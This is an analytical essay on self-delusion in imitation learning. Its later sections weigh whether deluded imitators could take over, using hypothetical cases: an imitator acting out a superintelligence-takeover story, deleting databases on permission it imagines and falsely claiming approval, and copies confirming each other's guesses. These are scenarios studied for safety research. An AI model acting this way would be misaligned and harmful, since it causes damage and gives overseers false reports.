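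More often, the imitator sees clues that reveal most of the hidden information. Suppose each game has a label that correctly identifies the prize box 99% of the time. The imitator opens the labelled box 99% of the time and the other box 1% of the time. It wins 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 98% of games, but conditioning on its own choice makes it certain of winning every time. Its confidence is only two percentage points too high on average. But in the 1% of games where it opens the other box, it is certain of winning when its chance is only 1%.

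Ortega and colleagues expect such clues to make the effect negligible in many practical domains, but give no measurements to support this. The label example suggests that average performance could hide the problem anyway, since almost all of the error falls on the unusual cases.

### Why more data and larger models do not help

In every recording of the box game, a prize follows the opening of a box. A model that predicts the prize with certainty has a training loss of zero, while one that gives it a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 every time, even though 1/2 is correct for the model's own actions. Training therefore pushes the model towards a certainty that will mislead it when it acts, and a larger model or more data only brings it closer to that certainty.

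*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) distinguishes the *observational distribution*, which the demonstrations follow, from the *interventional distribution*, which results when the imitator acts on its own policy. Hidden variables can make the two differ substantially. More demonstrations may therefore provide no information about the interventional distribution, even though they improve the estimate of the observational one.

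Ortega and colleagues point out that engineers can't reliably look up what the expert would do after an imitator's action, even in a dataset that contains every possible sequence. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 at a point where the recorded expert pulled arm 1. The engineers could search for another recording that begins with arm 3 and continue from there, but the expert in that recording probably pulled arm 3 because it was the best arm, so the recording comes from a different game. Ortega and colleagues conclude that engineers have to add assumptions about the hidden information.

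Douglas and colleagues produced the delusion in a small trained network. They built a game in which a player opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches into a secret arrangement. The first ten settings were the same in every game, and the last five changed at random. The experts in the training data always knew the whole code, so whenever they flipped one of the last five switches, it ended up in the right position. The network could learn the first ten settings but had to guess the rest, and its training data gave it reason to expect that every switch it flipped was now correct. The measured gap between its predictions about whether the lock would open and the truth was about 1.39 nats, compared with zero if there were no delusion.

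### Drifting off course

Imitation learning has a better-known problem called *compounding error*. An imitator learning to drive from recordings of a human steers slightly wrong and ends up half a metre from the centre of the lane. The human was never in that position, so the imitator has no good example to follow. It then steers worse and ends up in a position even less like those in the recordings.

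This problem comes from imperfect learning. A model that matched the driver exactly would drift no more than the driver does, and an imperfect model would benefit from recordings of people recovering from bad positions. But self-delusion affects even a perfect predictor. The bandit shows the difference because the expert sometimes pulls each arm and each arm sometimes pays, so any sequence of pulls and payouts will appear in a large enough set of recordings. An imitator that has learned from all of them never encounters an unfamiliar situation.

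Swamy and colleagues treat the effect of hidden information as a form of *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs a model sees in training and in use. That description is accurate, since a deluded imitator does produce histories that are rare in the recordings, such as 19 pulls of a single arm that hardly ever pays. But the imitator still correctly predicts what the expert would do after such a history. If a real expert had pulled arm 3 that often, arm 3 would almost certainly be the best arm, and the poor payouts would be bad luck. Further recordings of similar histories would confirm the prediction.

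### Learning the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is almost always on while the driver is braking, so the network can predict braking very well from the light alone. When the network drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake. A second network, trained with the dashboard hidden, has to learn about pedestrians and drives well.

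An imitator can learn to predict an expert's actions from things that correlate with them but don't cause them. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" calls this *causal misidentification* and demonstrates it in several simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, one network saw the player's previous action printed on the screen as a small number. It predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than a network that didn't see the number, but it scored lower when it played. The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them, but covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

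In the pedestrian case, the network can see everything the driver relied on but uses the wrong part of the image, so hiding the misleading cue solves the problem. A deluded imitator lacks something the demonstrator relied on, and the past actions it uses as a cue were informative when the demonstrator produced them. Hiding past actions from the bandit imitator would stop the delusion, but the imitator could no longer tell which arm had produced each reward, so it would never find the best one.

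Both problems can make an imitator repeat itself, so they are hard to tell apart in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained imitators to control a simulated running robot with a target speed that only the expert could see. The imitators saw whether they were above or below the target. A record of the last five steps should have helped them find the right speed, but it made behavioural cloning worse. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, describes both problems in one framework by treating the hazard on the road as a hidden variable that causes the driver to brake and the light to come on. This is mathematically valid, but an engineer still needs to know whether to remove a cue from the input or supply a missing one.

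### Goal-directed agents that predict themselves

A goal-directed agent need not have this problem. In reinforcement learning and control theory, the agent's model of the world usually takes an action as an input and predicts what will happen if the agent takes it, without assigning a probability to the action itself. The model therefore has no factor P(a | θ) to remove, so the agent arrives at the correct beliefs without any special treatment of its own actions, as Ortega and colleagues note.

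AIXI is the most general agent of this kind. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a theoretical standard for general intelligence, and no computer could run it exactly. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Each hypothesis about the environment takes AIXI's actions as inputs and predicts only its *percepts*, which are its observations and rewards. AIXI therefore updates the weights when it receives a percept, but not when it acts.

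AIXI models itself as standing outside the world, like someone playing a video game, but a real machine is part of the world and runs on the same physics. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called *joint AIXI*, which uses a single universal predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It still chooses actions for their expected reward, but its hypotheses also predict its actions, so every action raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it.

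They prove that this can prevent joint AIXI from learning an almost trivial environment, in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and the environment sends the same digit back. Standard AIXI's predictor always keeps some weight on the right hypothesis, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of replies never falls below a fixed positive number. With joint AIXI's predictor, some sequences of actions make this probability shrink towards zero as the sequence grows. However long the pattern has held, the predictor still gives the wrong digit enough probability, often enough, that its total error grows without limit.

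The proof doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly. The troublesome sequences are worst cases that no computer program could generate, and joint AIXI might never choose them. The universal predictor's probabilities add up to less than 1 because some probability is reserved for the sequence stopping. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

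This failure is related to self-delusion, since in both cases actions shift the weights of hypotheses about the world. But nothing in the copying environment is hidden from the agent, and rescaling wouldn't help the bandit imitator because its probabilities already add up to 1. A closer parallel is another predictor that Wyeth and Hutter define, which keeps joint AIXI's hypotheses but scores each one only on its predictions of percepts. This amounts to dropping P(a | θ). Up to a constant factor, this predictor gives the true percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's does.

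Predicting one's own actions is not enough to cause a delusion. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* describes an agent, Self-AIXI, that learns by predicting its own actions. According to Wyeth and Hutter, Self-AIXI assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, so it does not treat its actions as evidence about the environment.

Sometimes, though, an agent's own action is evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If the players are identical copies of one program, each player's choice is excellent evidence of what the other will do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) therefore design agents that use their own actions as evidence. They show that the agents' predictions converge on the truth provided that the true universe,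 including the agent itself, is among their hypotheses. The bandit imitator doesn't meet this condition, because its hypotheses differ over which arm is best, but under all of them every pull comes from an expert who knew the best arm.

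## Can an imitator work out from recordings what the human knew?

An imitator that learns nothing from its own choices cannot delude itself, but it still has to work out what the demonstrator knew from how the world responds to its actions. Ortega and colleagues give a rule for doing this that works well in the bandit game. Elsewhere, the rule depends on conditions that recordings of people often don't meet.

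### Guess, act and learn from the result

The imitator keeps a probability for each possible value of the hidden information θ, such as which of the five arms is best. In every round it goes through three steps:

1. It draws one value of θ at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. It acts as the expert would if that value were true.
3. It observes the result, multiplies the probability of each value of θ by the probability of that result under it, and rescales.

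The imitator never updates on the action itself. In symbols, it draws its next action from

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations) = Σ P(next action | θ, past) × P(θ | do(past actions), past observations),

where the sum runs over all values of θ. Drawing a guess and then acting on it gives every action exactly this probability, without anyone having to compute the sum.

After pulling arm 3 and winning nothing, the imitator guesses that arm 3 is best with probability 1/13, and each other arm with probability 3/13. If it guesses arm 5, it pulls arm 5 with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1, because the expert didn't always pull the best arm either.

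This is *Thompson sampling*, an established method for choosing under uncertainty. The player repeatedly guesses which situation it is in and acts on the guess. While it is very uncertain, its guesses vary, so it tries many things. As evidence builds up, it guesses unlikely possibilities less often. Ortega and colleagues derive the method from the requirement that past actions count as interventions, though engineers often treat it as a rule of thumb.

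Ortega and Braun's *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) shows that the imitator's behaviour converges to that of the expert suited to the actual environment if two mild conditions hold. *Boundedness* roughly means that an unlucky start cannot distort the evidence forever. *Consistency* roughly means that if the imitator can never tell two possibilities apart, both must call for the same behaviour.

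The observations also have to reveal the hidden information while it is still useful. Swamy and colleagues note that a learner cannot refine its estimate if the hidden information keeps changing and each value shows up in only one step. For example, the trader with the private data source bases every trade on fresh news, so an imitator learns nothing about the next trade from the outcome of the last one. An imitator that followed the rule perfectly would have accurate beliefs but would still buy and sell at random forever.

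### The same recordings can fit opposite causes

To follow the rule, the imitator needs a model of how the expert acts and how the world responds for each value of θ. The recordings don't include θ, so the imitator or its designers must also work out what θ is and how it relates to everything else.

In the box game, for example, the recordings look the same whether someone hid the prize first and told the expert where it was, or the expert picked a box at random and the host then put the prize inside it.

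| | Prize hidden first | Prize put in the chosen box |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with box 1 and a prize | 50% | 50% |
| Recordings with box 2 and a prize | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a prize if the imitator picks at random | 50% | 100% |

Certainty of winning is therefore correct in one game and a delusion in the other, and more recordings can't settle which game it is.

Written language has a similar ambiguity. "The meeting is on Tuesday" may report someone else's decision or may be the decision itself. An imitator that writes it on behalf of the organiser makes it true and can rely on it afterwards. But the imitator is only guessing if it writes the sentence in place of a colleague who had checked the calendar.

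In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning to act from recordings alone an open problem. Recordings don't show how the same expert would have responded to the imitator's own choices, so engineers would have to supply hypotheses about the hidden information. They saw no clear way to build such hypotheses into the training.

### A test for when copying works

If engineers do know what causes what, they can determine whether imitation is possible. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, 2022) assume that an engineer has a *causal diagram*, which shows each variable with arrows to whatever it directly affects. The diagram includes variables missing from the recordings. They call the demonstrator's performance *imitable* if the engineer can use the recordings to compute a policy that produces the same distribution of outcomes. The policy has to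 work for every set of facts that fits the diagram.

Copying always works if the imitator sees everything that influenced the demonstrator's action, which is the causal justification for ordinary behavioural cloning. If the imitator sees less, the engineer can apply a test called the *π-backdoor criterion*. The engineer deletes the arrows that lead out of the action in the causal diagram, so that any remaining connection between action and outcome comes from something other than the action's effects. Imitation is possible if and only if the imitator can see a set of variables that blocks every such connection. The imitator then copies how the demonstrator's action depended on those variables.

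Zhang and colleagues illustrate the test with drones that film cars on a motorway. The recordings show the cars' speeds and positions, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver could see. In a simplified version, the traffic and the light are each 0 or 1, with all combinations equally likely, and the right action is to accelerate only if the two match. The driver always gets it right and scores 1. In the recordings, though, the driver accelerates half the time whatever the traffic is doing, so the cloned policy accelerates at random half the time and scores 0.5.

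The light causes the trouble because it affects both what the driver does and what the driver should do. Hidden information that only distracts the driver, without affecting the outcome, is harmless because the clone still does as well as the driver on average.

Knowing the effects of actions isn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which an engineer could calculate exactly what any policy would achieve. The demonstrator always succeeds, but every policy the imitator could follow succeeds only half the time, because the imitator lacks the fact that determines which action is right.

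The original test covers a single decision. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient test for a series of decisions. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) studies what becomes possible when engineers also know that some variables are unrelated in particular circumstances. Zhang and colleagues themselves show that the frequencies in the recordings sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone does not.

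All of this work starts from a diagram, which engineers have to get from somewhere other than the recordings. They can probably draw a reasonable one for motorway driving, but for text from the web, nobody could list what each writer knew when writing each sentence.

### What further assumptions make possible

Engineers have nevertheless trained robots to perform well by having them imitate better-informed experts. According to Swamy and colleagues, this works because the hidden information affects later observations, so a learner can catch up over time.

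Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, prove that recordings alone can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden information, θ, must stay fixed throughout each recording, and each recording must include every action in every situation infinitely many times. Each recording then shows how its environment responds to every action, even though it omits θ. The imitator compares the responses it gets with those in each recording, without counting its own choices as evidence. It gives more weight to the recordings that match and acts as the experts in them did.

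The bandit expert's mistakes help the imitator. The expert pulls every arm at least 10% of the time, so a long recording shows how often each arm pays. If the expert pulled only the best arm, the recording would not show how often the others pay, and an imitator that tried an arm and won nothing could not judge how strongly this counted against that arm.

The proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length, so the practical method of Vuorio and colleagues lets the imitator practise in the environment. The imitator learns from this practice how hidden conditions change the way the environment responds. It uses that knowledge to estimate the condition behind each expert recording, then clones what the expert did under each estimated condition.

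Vuorio and colleagues tried this on three simulated control tasks. In one, the imitator had to land a spacecraft without knowing, as the expert did, whether the controls for its left and right engines were swapped. The method clearly outperformed ordinary cloning in all three tasks, and in two it matched an imitator that could consult the expert during training. But the hidden condition stayed fixed throughout each run. Vuorio and colleagues point out that a real car may meet new hidden conditions on every stretch of road.

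Later methods make other assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes what only the expert knows from disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator can see. An airline's pricing experts, for instance, know about seasonal demand but not about the changes in operating costs that also shift the final price. The method assumes that such disturbances add to the expert's intended action, and that disturbances separated by more than a known number of steps are independent of each other. It can then use older history to help separate the intended action from the disturbance.

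This method does not recover what the expert knew. The resulting policy averages over what the expert might have known, and it estimates those possibilities from the whole history, including past actions. So although the method corrects for the disturbances, it wouldn't by itself stop an imitator from treating its own earlier actions as evidence.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* assumes that engineers know the causal diagram, that influences fade within a fixed period and that the imitator can practise in the environment. In its main example, a simulated ant-like robot walks through a maze. The expert sees which way the robot is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Methods that used every available input learned to rely on the compass and almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. The new methods ignored the compass and averaged about 90% of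 the expert's success rate across the tasks. But the researchers had added the wind and the compass themselves, so they knew which input to leave out.

### Mistakes that an informed person never makes

An imitator that follows the rule learns by trying things, even if it has a correct model of the hidden information. In the bandit game, a bad pull wastes one round and leaves the arms unchanged, but some mistakes in other settings can't be undone.

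Suppose a doctor reads each patient's notes and prescribes penicillin to the 90% who tolerate it and another antibiotic to the 10% who are allergic. An imitator without the notes prescribes penicillin to a random 90% of patients and the other antibiotic to the rest. It therefore gives penicillin to an allergic patient in 9% of all cases, which the doctor never did. The imitator isn't deluded, since it doesn't treat its own prescription as evidence about the patient. A bad reaction would reveal the allergy, but too late to prevent the harm.

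The proofs that Thompson sampling works exclude such cases by assumption. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) requires the environment to be *recoverable*, meaning that an agent can follow the worst possible policy for some time and still regain most of the achievable value by switching to the best one. Under this assumption and a condition on how the agent discounts future rewards, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero. Without recoverability, the agent can fall into a trap and keep losing at the same rate forever.

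Swamy and colleagues likewise assume that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Their guarantee concerns average performance over an endless run, so any fixed number of early mistakes has no effect on it. That standard is reasonable for a robot learning its target speed, but not for a task where the first mistake may be fatal.

### People who already know do not look

A doctor who had lost the patient's notes would ask about allergies. The recorded doctor had read the notes and never needed to ask, so the imitator doesn't ask this harmless question either. Under the rule, the imitator always acts as the expert would under some guess about θ, so it gives zero probability to any action the expert wouldn't take under any value of θ. The case for imitation as a safe approach relies on the same property, because it keeps the imitator from doing things no person would do.

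*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between teacher and student the *imitation gap*. The paper proves that a student learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over all situations that look the same to the student. This average can be much worse than what a sensible person would do with the student's information.

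In their game Poisoned Doors, for example, one door gives 1 point but opens only with a code, which is the same in every game. Of the other doors, one gives 2 points and the rest take away 2, and their positions change each game. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. A student who doesn't know which door that is should learn the code by trial and error and earn 1 point every game. But the teacher never opens the coded door, so a student imitating the teacher learns to pick among the others at random. With four doors in total, that student loses an average of 2/3 of a point per game.

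In the experiment, the best results for pure imitation averaged −0.59. The best for pure reinforcement learning averaged 0, which fits an agent that avoids the bad doors but never finds the code. Standard combinations of the two reached −0.17. Weihs and colleagues' own method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It imitates the teacher where the student's view is enough to predict the teacher's action, and learns from reward everywhere else. Because ADVISOR closes the gap by adding a reward, the agent it trains is no longer a pure imitator.

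Some searches need less help. In another of their examples, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with ten squares on each side and the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student sees only the neighbouring squares. The teacher needs 10 steps. A sensible searcher walks towards one end and turns round if it sees that the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The averaged student picks a direction at random at every step until it can see an end, and takes about 91 steps on average.

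A deluded imitator would get to an end of the corridor faster, but by accident. After one step to the right, it would conclude that the goal was on the right and keep walking. An imitator that kept the same guess until it saw one of the ends would search just as directly without the false belief, and would know to turn back if the goal wasn't there. So Thompson sampling can find the goal in the corridor, where trying out a guess is a good way to search, but it can't find the code in Poisoned Doors, because the teacher wouldn't enter the code whichever guess was right.

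Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks, some of which they designed to exhibit the gap. Two of the more realistic tasks were set in simulated homes. When agents received the coordinates of their destination, those trained by imitation reached it 76.7% of the time and those trained by reinforcement learning 79.0%. When agents had to find an object of a given type, the success rates were 13.6% for imitation and 31.6% for reinforcement learning. This is what we would expect if imitation fails to teach searching, though the tasks differ in other ways too. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see as far as they could, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further.

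*IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for self-driving, makes the same point with a maze. If the expert always sees the goal, its recordings contain only direct routes, and the imitator never learns to explore. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) addresses this by having designers estimate in advance the penalty for exploring. The agent can then weigh exploring against copying the expert, but it relies on the designers' estimate because the recordings contain no exploration.

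### Is there a way out of the dilemma?

An imitator has to choose between self-delusion and unreliable inference only if it knows less than its demonstrator, works alone and has to act. Changing any of these conditions offers a way to avoid both, although each change has its own difficulty.

Designers can make ordinary cloning work by giving the imitator the same information as the demonstrator, or by limiting the demonstrator to the information the imitator will have. For example, if a person controls a robot using only the robot's own cameras, the recordings will show the person turning the cameras to look around.

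Several recent projects adjust the teacher in a similar way. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), which trains language-model agents, describes a trade-off in which a teacher with more information performs better but is harder to copy. It therefore restricts the teacher to behaviour close to that of an expert without the extra information. In *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), one teacher sees all eight squares around it while its student sees only the three in front, so the teacher has to change its behaviour to something the student can copy. *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares lessons from a planner given the locations of all objects with lessons from one that has to search room by room. Engineers can modify all of these teachers because they are programs, but they can't have the people who wrote existing text write it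 again with less knowledge.

An imitator could also ask a human for help. The one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed asks the demonstrator to take over when its candidate policies disagree, but it wouldn't ask at the right moments here. Given recordings of the trader, the candidates would all come to predict buying and selling with equal probability, so the imitator would trade at random without asking. A designer would need to make it ask when it is uncertain about what the trader knew, and someone with that knowledge would need to be available to answer.

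An imitator that stops whenever it is unsure of the demonstrator's next action faces a similar problem. If a demonstrator chose each of two actions half the time, they may have known something that decided the choice, or they may not have cared. The recordings don't always show which, so the imitator would often stop over trivial choices. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example when the imitator is driving in the fast lane of a motorway.

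## Does self-delusion make an imitator dangerous, or only less competent?

An imitator that lacks its demonstrator's information can cause harm that the demonstrator never caused. Most of this harm looks like malpractice, because the imitator does what its demonstrator would do if the demonstrator held the same false beliefs. People who act on false beliefs can kill patients or start wars without wanting power over anyone. So even if imitators are not safe in general, it could still be true that they would not wipe out humanity.

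### One mistake from ignorance, another from delusion

In the penicillin example, the imitator lacks the doctor's notes and gives penicillin to a random 90% of patients, so 9% of all patients are allergic and get it anyway. Any imitator without the notes would make this mistake, deluded or not. A deluded imitator also assigns zero probability to an allergy once it has prescribed penicillin, because everyone who received the drug in the recordings tolerated it, but the true chance of an allergy is still 10%.

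Suppose the patient then develops a rash. Let half of allergic patients get an early rash from penicillin, and let 5% of the others get one for unrelated reasons, such as a virus. For an imitator that treats its prescription as an intervention, the chance of an allergy rises to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

For the deluded imitator, it stays at zero. Whenever the recorded doctor saw such a rash, the notes had already ruled out an allergy, so the doctor rightly continued the treatment. The deluded imitator continues it too, although more than half of its patients with a rash on penicillin are allergic. An imitator following the Thompson sampling rule would guess "allergic" and switch drugs 53% of the time.

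### Who could tell the imitator from the doctor?

Cohen and Hutter base their safety argument on the pressure that training puts on an imitator to become indistinguishable from a human. In this example, training can't improve the imitator any further. Without the notes, the best possible prediction of the doctor's prescriptions gives penicillin a probability of 90%, so the training penalty is already as low as it can be.

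Whether a judge could still spot the imitator depends on what the judge sees. The figures below assume that all allergic patients who take penicillin eventually have a visible reaction that no other patients have.

| What the judge sees | Share of patients that exposes the imitator | Patients needed for a 95% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions only | 0% | No number is enough |
| Prescriptions and reactions | 9% | 32 |
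| Prescriptions and allergy notes | 18% | 16 |

The last row has the highest share because a judge with the notes can also identify the 9% of patients who could have had penicillin but got the other drug. A judge who sees only the prescriptions could read a million of them without finding anything wrong. Behavioural cloning is no better as a test, because it compares the imitator's probabilities with the doctor's choices and involves no follow-up of patients the imitator treated.

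A judge could recognise a takeover without seeing any hidden notes, because it would consist of actions that no person has ever taken. Without the notes, however, the judge can miss ordinary actions taken at the wrong moment. This problem weakens indistinguishability as a general test of safety, but does much less to undermine Cohen and Hutter's narrow conclusion about extinction.

Self-delusion also makes it less clear what counts as faithful imitation. Ortega and colleagues use the game theory concept of an *information set*, a group of positions that a player can't tell apart and so must play with the same strategy. Allergic and non-allergic patients are in different information sets for the doctor but in the same one for the imitator, so the imitator has no strategy that matches the doctor's. It could in principle behave like a doctor who has lost the notes, but the recordings contain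 no such doctor, and an imitator that gives out penicillin at random resembles neither that doctor nor the recorded one.

### Why the theorem about bad events does not help

Cohen and colleagues proved that events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when their imitator acts, which asks for help when uncertain. When the doctor treats patients, the probability of an allergic reaction to penicillin is zero. But if the imitator treats 100 patients without the notes, the probability of at least one such reaction is about 99.99%.

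The theorem is correct, but one of its assumptions fails. The proof requires the demonstrator to choose actions using only the history that the imitator also sees. The doctor seems to break this rule by reading the notes, but to anyone without them, the doctor appears to choose at random, with a 90% chance of penicillin. The imitator's candidates can include such a policy, and the imitator can match it exactly.

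The fairness assumption fails here. It requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the formal definition tests this by comparing the probabilities of the next observation given the visible history. The probability of a reaction to penicillin is zero when the doctor chooses it and 10% when the imitator does. The hidden notes therefore make the environment unfair, even though the drug's effect on a given patient doesn't depend on who prescribed it.

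The doctor isn't a fair demonstrator either. At a follow-up visit, a doctor with the notes would continue every course of penicillin a doctor started, but would stop one in ten of those the imitator started.

If nobody records the reactions at home, the environment may look fair, but the theorem still doesn't cover them, because it applies only to events made up of visible actions and observations.

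Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear what imitation achieves if the environment responds differently to the same action depending on who chose it. They don't apply this to hidden information, but the application follows from their definition. They also point out that if an event never happens while the demonstrator is acting, there may be an arbitrarily good reason for that. Here the reason is in the notes, which the imitator cannot see.

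Some of their other results do not need fairness. If the doctor's average behaviour is among the candidates, the imitator still asks for help less and less often, and its probabilities still approach the doctor's. But in this example they approach 90% and 10%, and an imitator that acts on those probabilities harms 9% of patients.

Recording who chose each action gives some protection against the delusion. A candidate policy can use this record to learn that doctors reverse some of the imitator's prescriptions and none of their own. But the imitator gets this evidence only when a doctor takes over, which becomes rare.

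### Situations that no human produced

If the patient develops a rash, the deluded imitator has misleading examples to follow, because doctors have seen rashes in patients who tolerate penicillin. The recordings don't show what the doctor would do after a severe allergic reaction, because the doctor never caused one.

The game with the prize and the frog has the same gap, since the expert never finds a frog. An imitator that has found one in box 1 would have to compute

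P(next action | box 1, frog) = P(box 1, frog, next action) / P(box 1, frog) = 0/0,

which has no value. We can say what a sensible person would do, which is to open the other box, but that answer comes from our knowledge of people and boxes. The recordings fit every possible next action equally well.

Training can't penalise an imitator for what it does in such situations, and hidden information can make them common. The imitator finds a frog in half of its games, and 9% of the patients in the penicillin example will have a reaction that the doctor never had to treat.

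The gap also weakens Cohen and Hutter's reply to the worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* about a planner with inhuman goals. Human data can't directly rule out a planner that behaves differently only after a frog, so only the preference for simple explanations counts against such a planner.

The seriousness of the gap depends on what else the imitator has learned. A robot that has copied a single expert may do something arbitrary. A language model has been trained on text about people who noticed their bad guesses and tried again, and about doctors who treated severe allergic reactions, so it can draw on those examples. Even an arbitrary response is far more likely to be useless than to begin a workable plan to seize control.

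### Why a deluded imitator is an unlikely usurper

There is a more general reason to expect incompetence rather than a takeover. With past actions and observations fixed, an imitator's probability for its next action is

P(next action | past) = Σ P(next action | θ, past) × (its belief in θ),

where the sum runs over all possible values of the hidden information θ. Self-delusion distorts the beliefs, but it doesn't change what the demonstrator would do if a given θ were true. A deluded imitator therefore can't give any action more probability than the demonstrator would under the most favourable θ. If nothing the demonstrator could learn would lead them to seize power, then no delusion will lead the imitator to do so. Ortega and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves, but it follows from their formulas. It holds only for an accurate imitator, and only in situations that the recordings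 cover.

Taking control of a society would also require correct beliefs over a long time, since people would resist and many steps would fail. Cohen and Hutter note that any agent pursuing a goal needs beliefs about the consequences of its actions. Self-delusion corrupts those beliefs. If a plan has 20 steps and the imitator has an independent 90% chance of being right about each, it has a 12% chance of being right about all of them. A deluded imitator also tends not to notice its mistakes.

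In the padlock game of Douglas and colleagues, a delusion can keep a player from opening the lock. A player who doesn't know the last five switches has a 1 in 32 chance of guessing them all correctly. After a wrong guess, a player without the delusion would notice that the lock was still closed and keep trying combinations. But the experts in the training data never needed a second attempt, so the deluded player expects to have succeeded and has learned nothing about searching.

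Douglas and colleagues suggest using this weakness deliberately, by constructing training data so that a model imitates powerful agents but is wrong about which features of the world it controls. They also suggest combining it with *predictor-policy incoherence*, another weakness, in which a system chooses an action as if its later actions would be as poor as those of the average agent in its training data. Such a system avoids plans that need several good actions in a row, and a takeover would need many.

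Self-delusion has problems as a safety measure. A system that is wrong about what it controls can cause accidents, and it will be worse at the work its developers want from it. Self-delusion is also easy to undo, because anyone who obtained the model could train it further on its own actions, which Douglas and colleagues show reduces both weaknesses.

### Could an imitator talk itself into being a superintelligence?

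Gwern Branwen describes the scenario that comes closest to a dangerous self-delusion. An imitator infers from its own recent output that it is producing the early chapters of a story about a superintelligent AI, and it continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter note that Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

They see no reason why an imitator would adopt this explanation of its past actions unless someone deliberately started the story. Self-delusion suggests another way it could happen. Suppose the imitator initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to continuing such a story, then writes a line that is 100 times as likely in one as elsewhere. If it treats its own line as evidence, the probability rises to about 1 in 11. A second such line raises it to about 10 in 11.

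Their other reply works even then. Believing that it is superintelligent doesn't make an imitator more capable. The imitator would be continuing a story by a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. They can describe a superintelligence's strategy in broad terms and decide what happens in the story. But if someone connected the document to the internet while they were writing, the character's actions still wouldn't take over the world.

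This reply is convincing about takeover, as long as the imitator is roughly as capable as the authors it imitates. It is less convincing about smaller harms, because a system with access to email and a bank account could do real damage by acting out a fictional villain's cruder plans.

### When the false belief is that someone gave permission

The argument from the formula assumes that nothing the demonstrator could learn would justify a catastrophic action. This is probably true for most people and most catastrophes, but people do take drastic steps when they are permitted or ordered to, or in an emergency, and the recordings often leave out these circumstances. Douglas and colleagues describe deluded agents as acting as if they had made observations they never made. They don't discuss permission, but receiving it is a kind of observation.

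Suppose a company's staff delete a customer database only after a manager approves it by phone, and an imitator is trained on recordings that show the deletions but not the calls. Staff get approval for 30% of deletion requests and close the others. The imitator therefore starts deleting in 30% of cases, always without approval. Once it has deleted the first table, it treats this as evidence that the manager said yes, and deletes the rest. If a colleague asks whether the manager approved, it would answer "yes" as a human would, because everyone in the recordings who had got that far had approval. The answer would be false, though not intended to deceive, so asking the imitator would not work as a safety check.

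An imitator that gets no informative feedback acts as if a hidden fact were true about as often as it was true in the recordings. Suppose the operators of a power grid cut off a district once in 10,000 shifts, always because a private alarm warned them of a dangerous fault. An imitator that can't see the alarm would also cut off the district about once in 10,000 shifts, but at times unrelated to the faults. A thousand copies, each working one shift a day, would cause a needless blackout about every ten days and miss nearly every real fault.

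Running more copies therefore leads to more mistakes, and giving them more authority makes each mistake worse. The copies can also all make the same mistake. If the software always takes the most probable action instead of drawing one at random, every copy of the medical imitator gives penicillin to every patient. The proportion of patients harmed rises only from 9% to 10%, but every allergic patient is now harmed.

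Copies can also mislead each other. One copy treats another's guess as a statement by an informed person, because most similar statements in the training data came from informed people. A third copy that sees the first two agree may treat this as independent confirmation. Ortega and colleagues describe a related problem, in which retraining a language model on text that includes its own output only confirms its delusions.

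### Asking for success can make an imitator reckless

Operators can also introduce a delusion. They often get good performance from an imitator by starting its record with a marker indicating that the attempt succeeded, then letting it predict the actions that followed. Ortega and colleagues object that choosing the goal is itself an action, so treating the marker as evidence gives the imitator false information about its circumstances.

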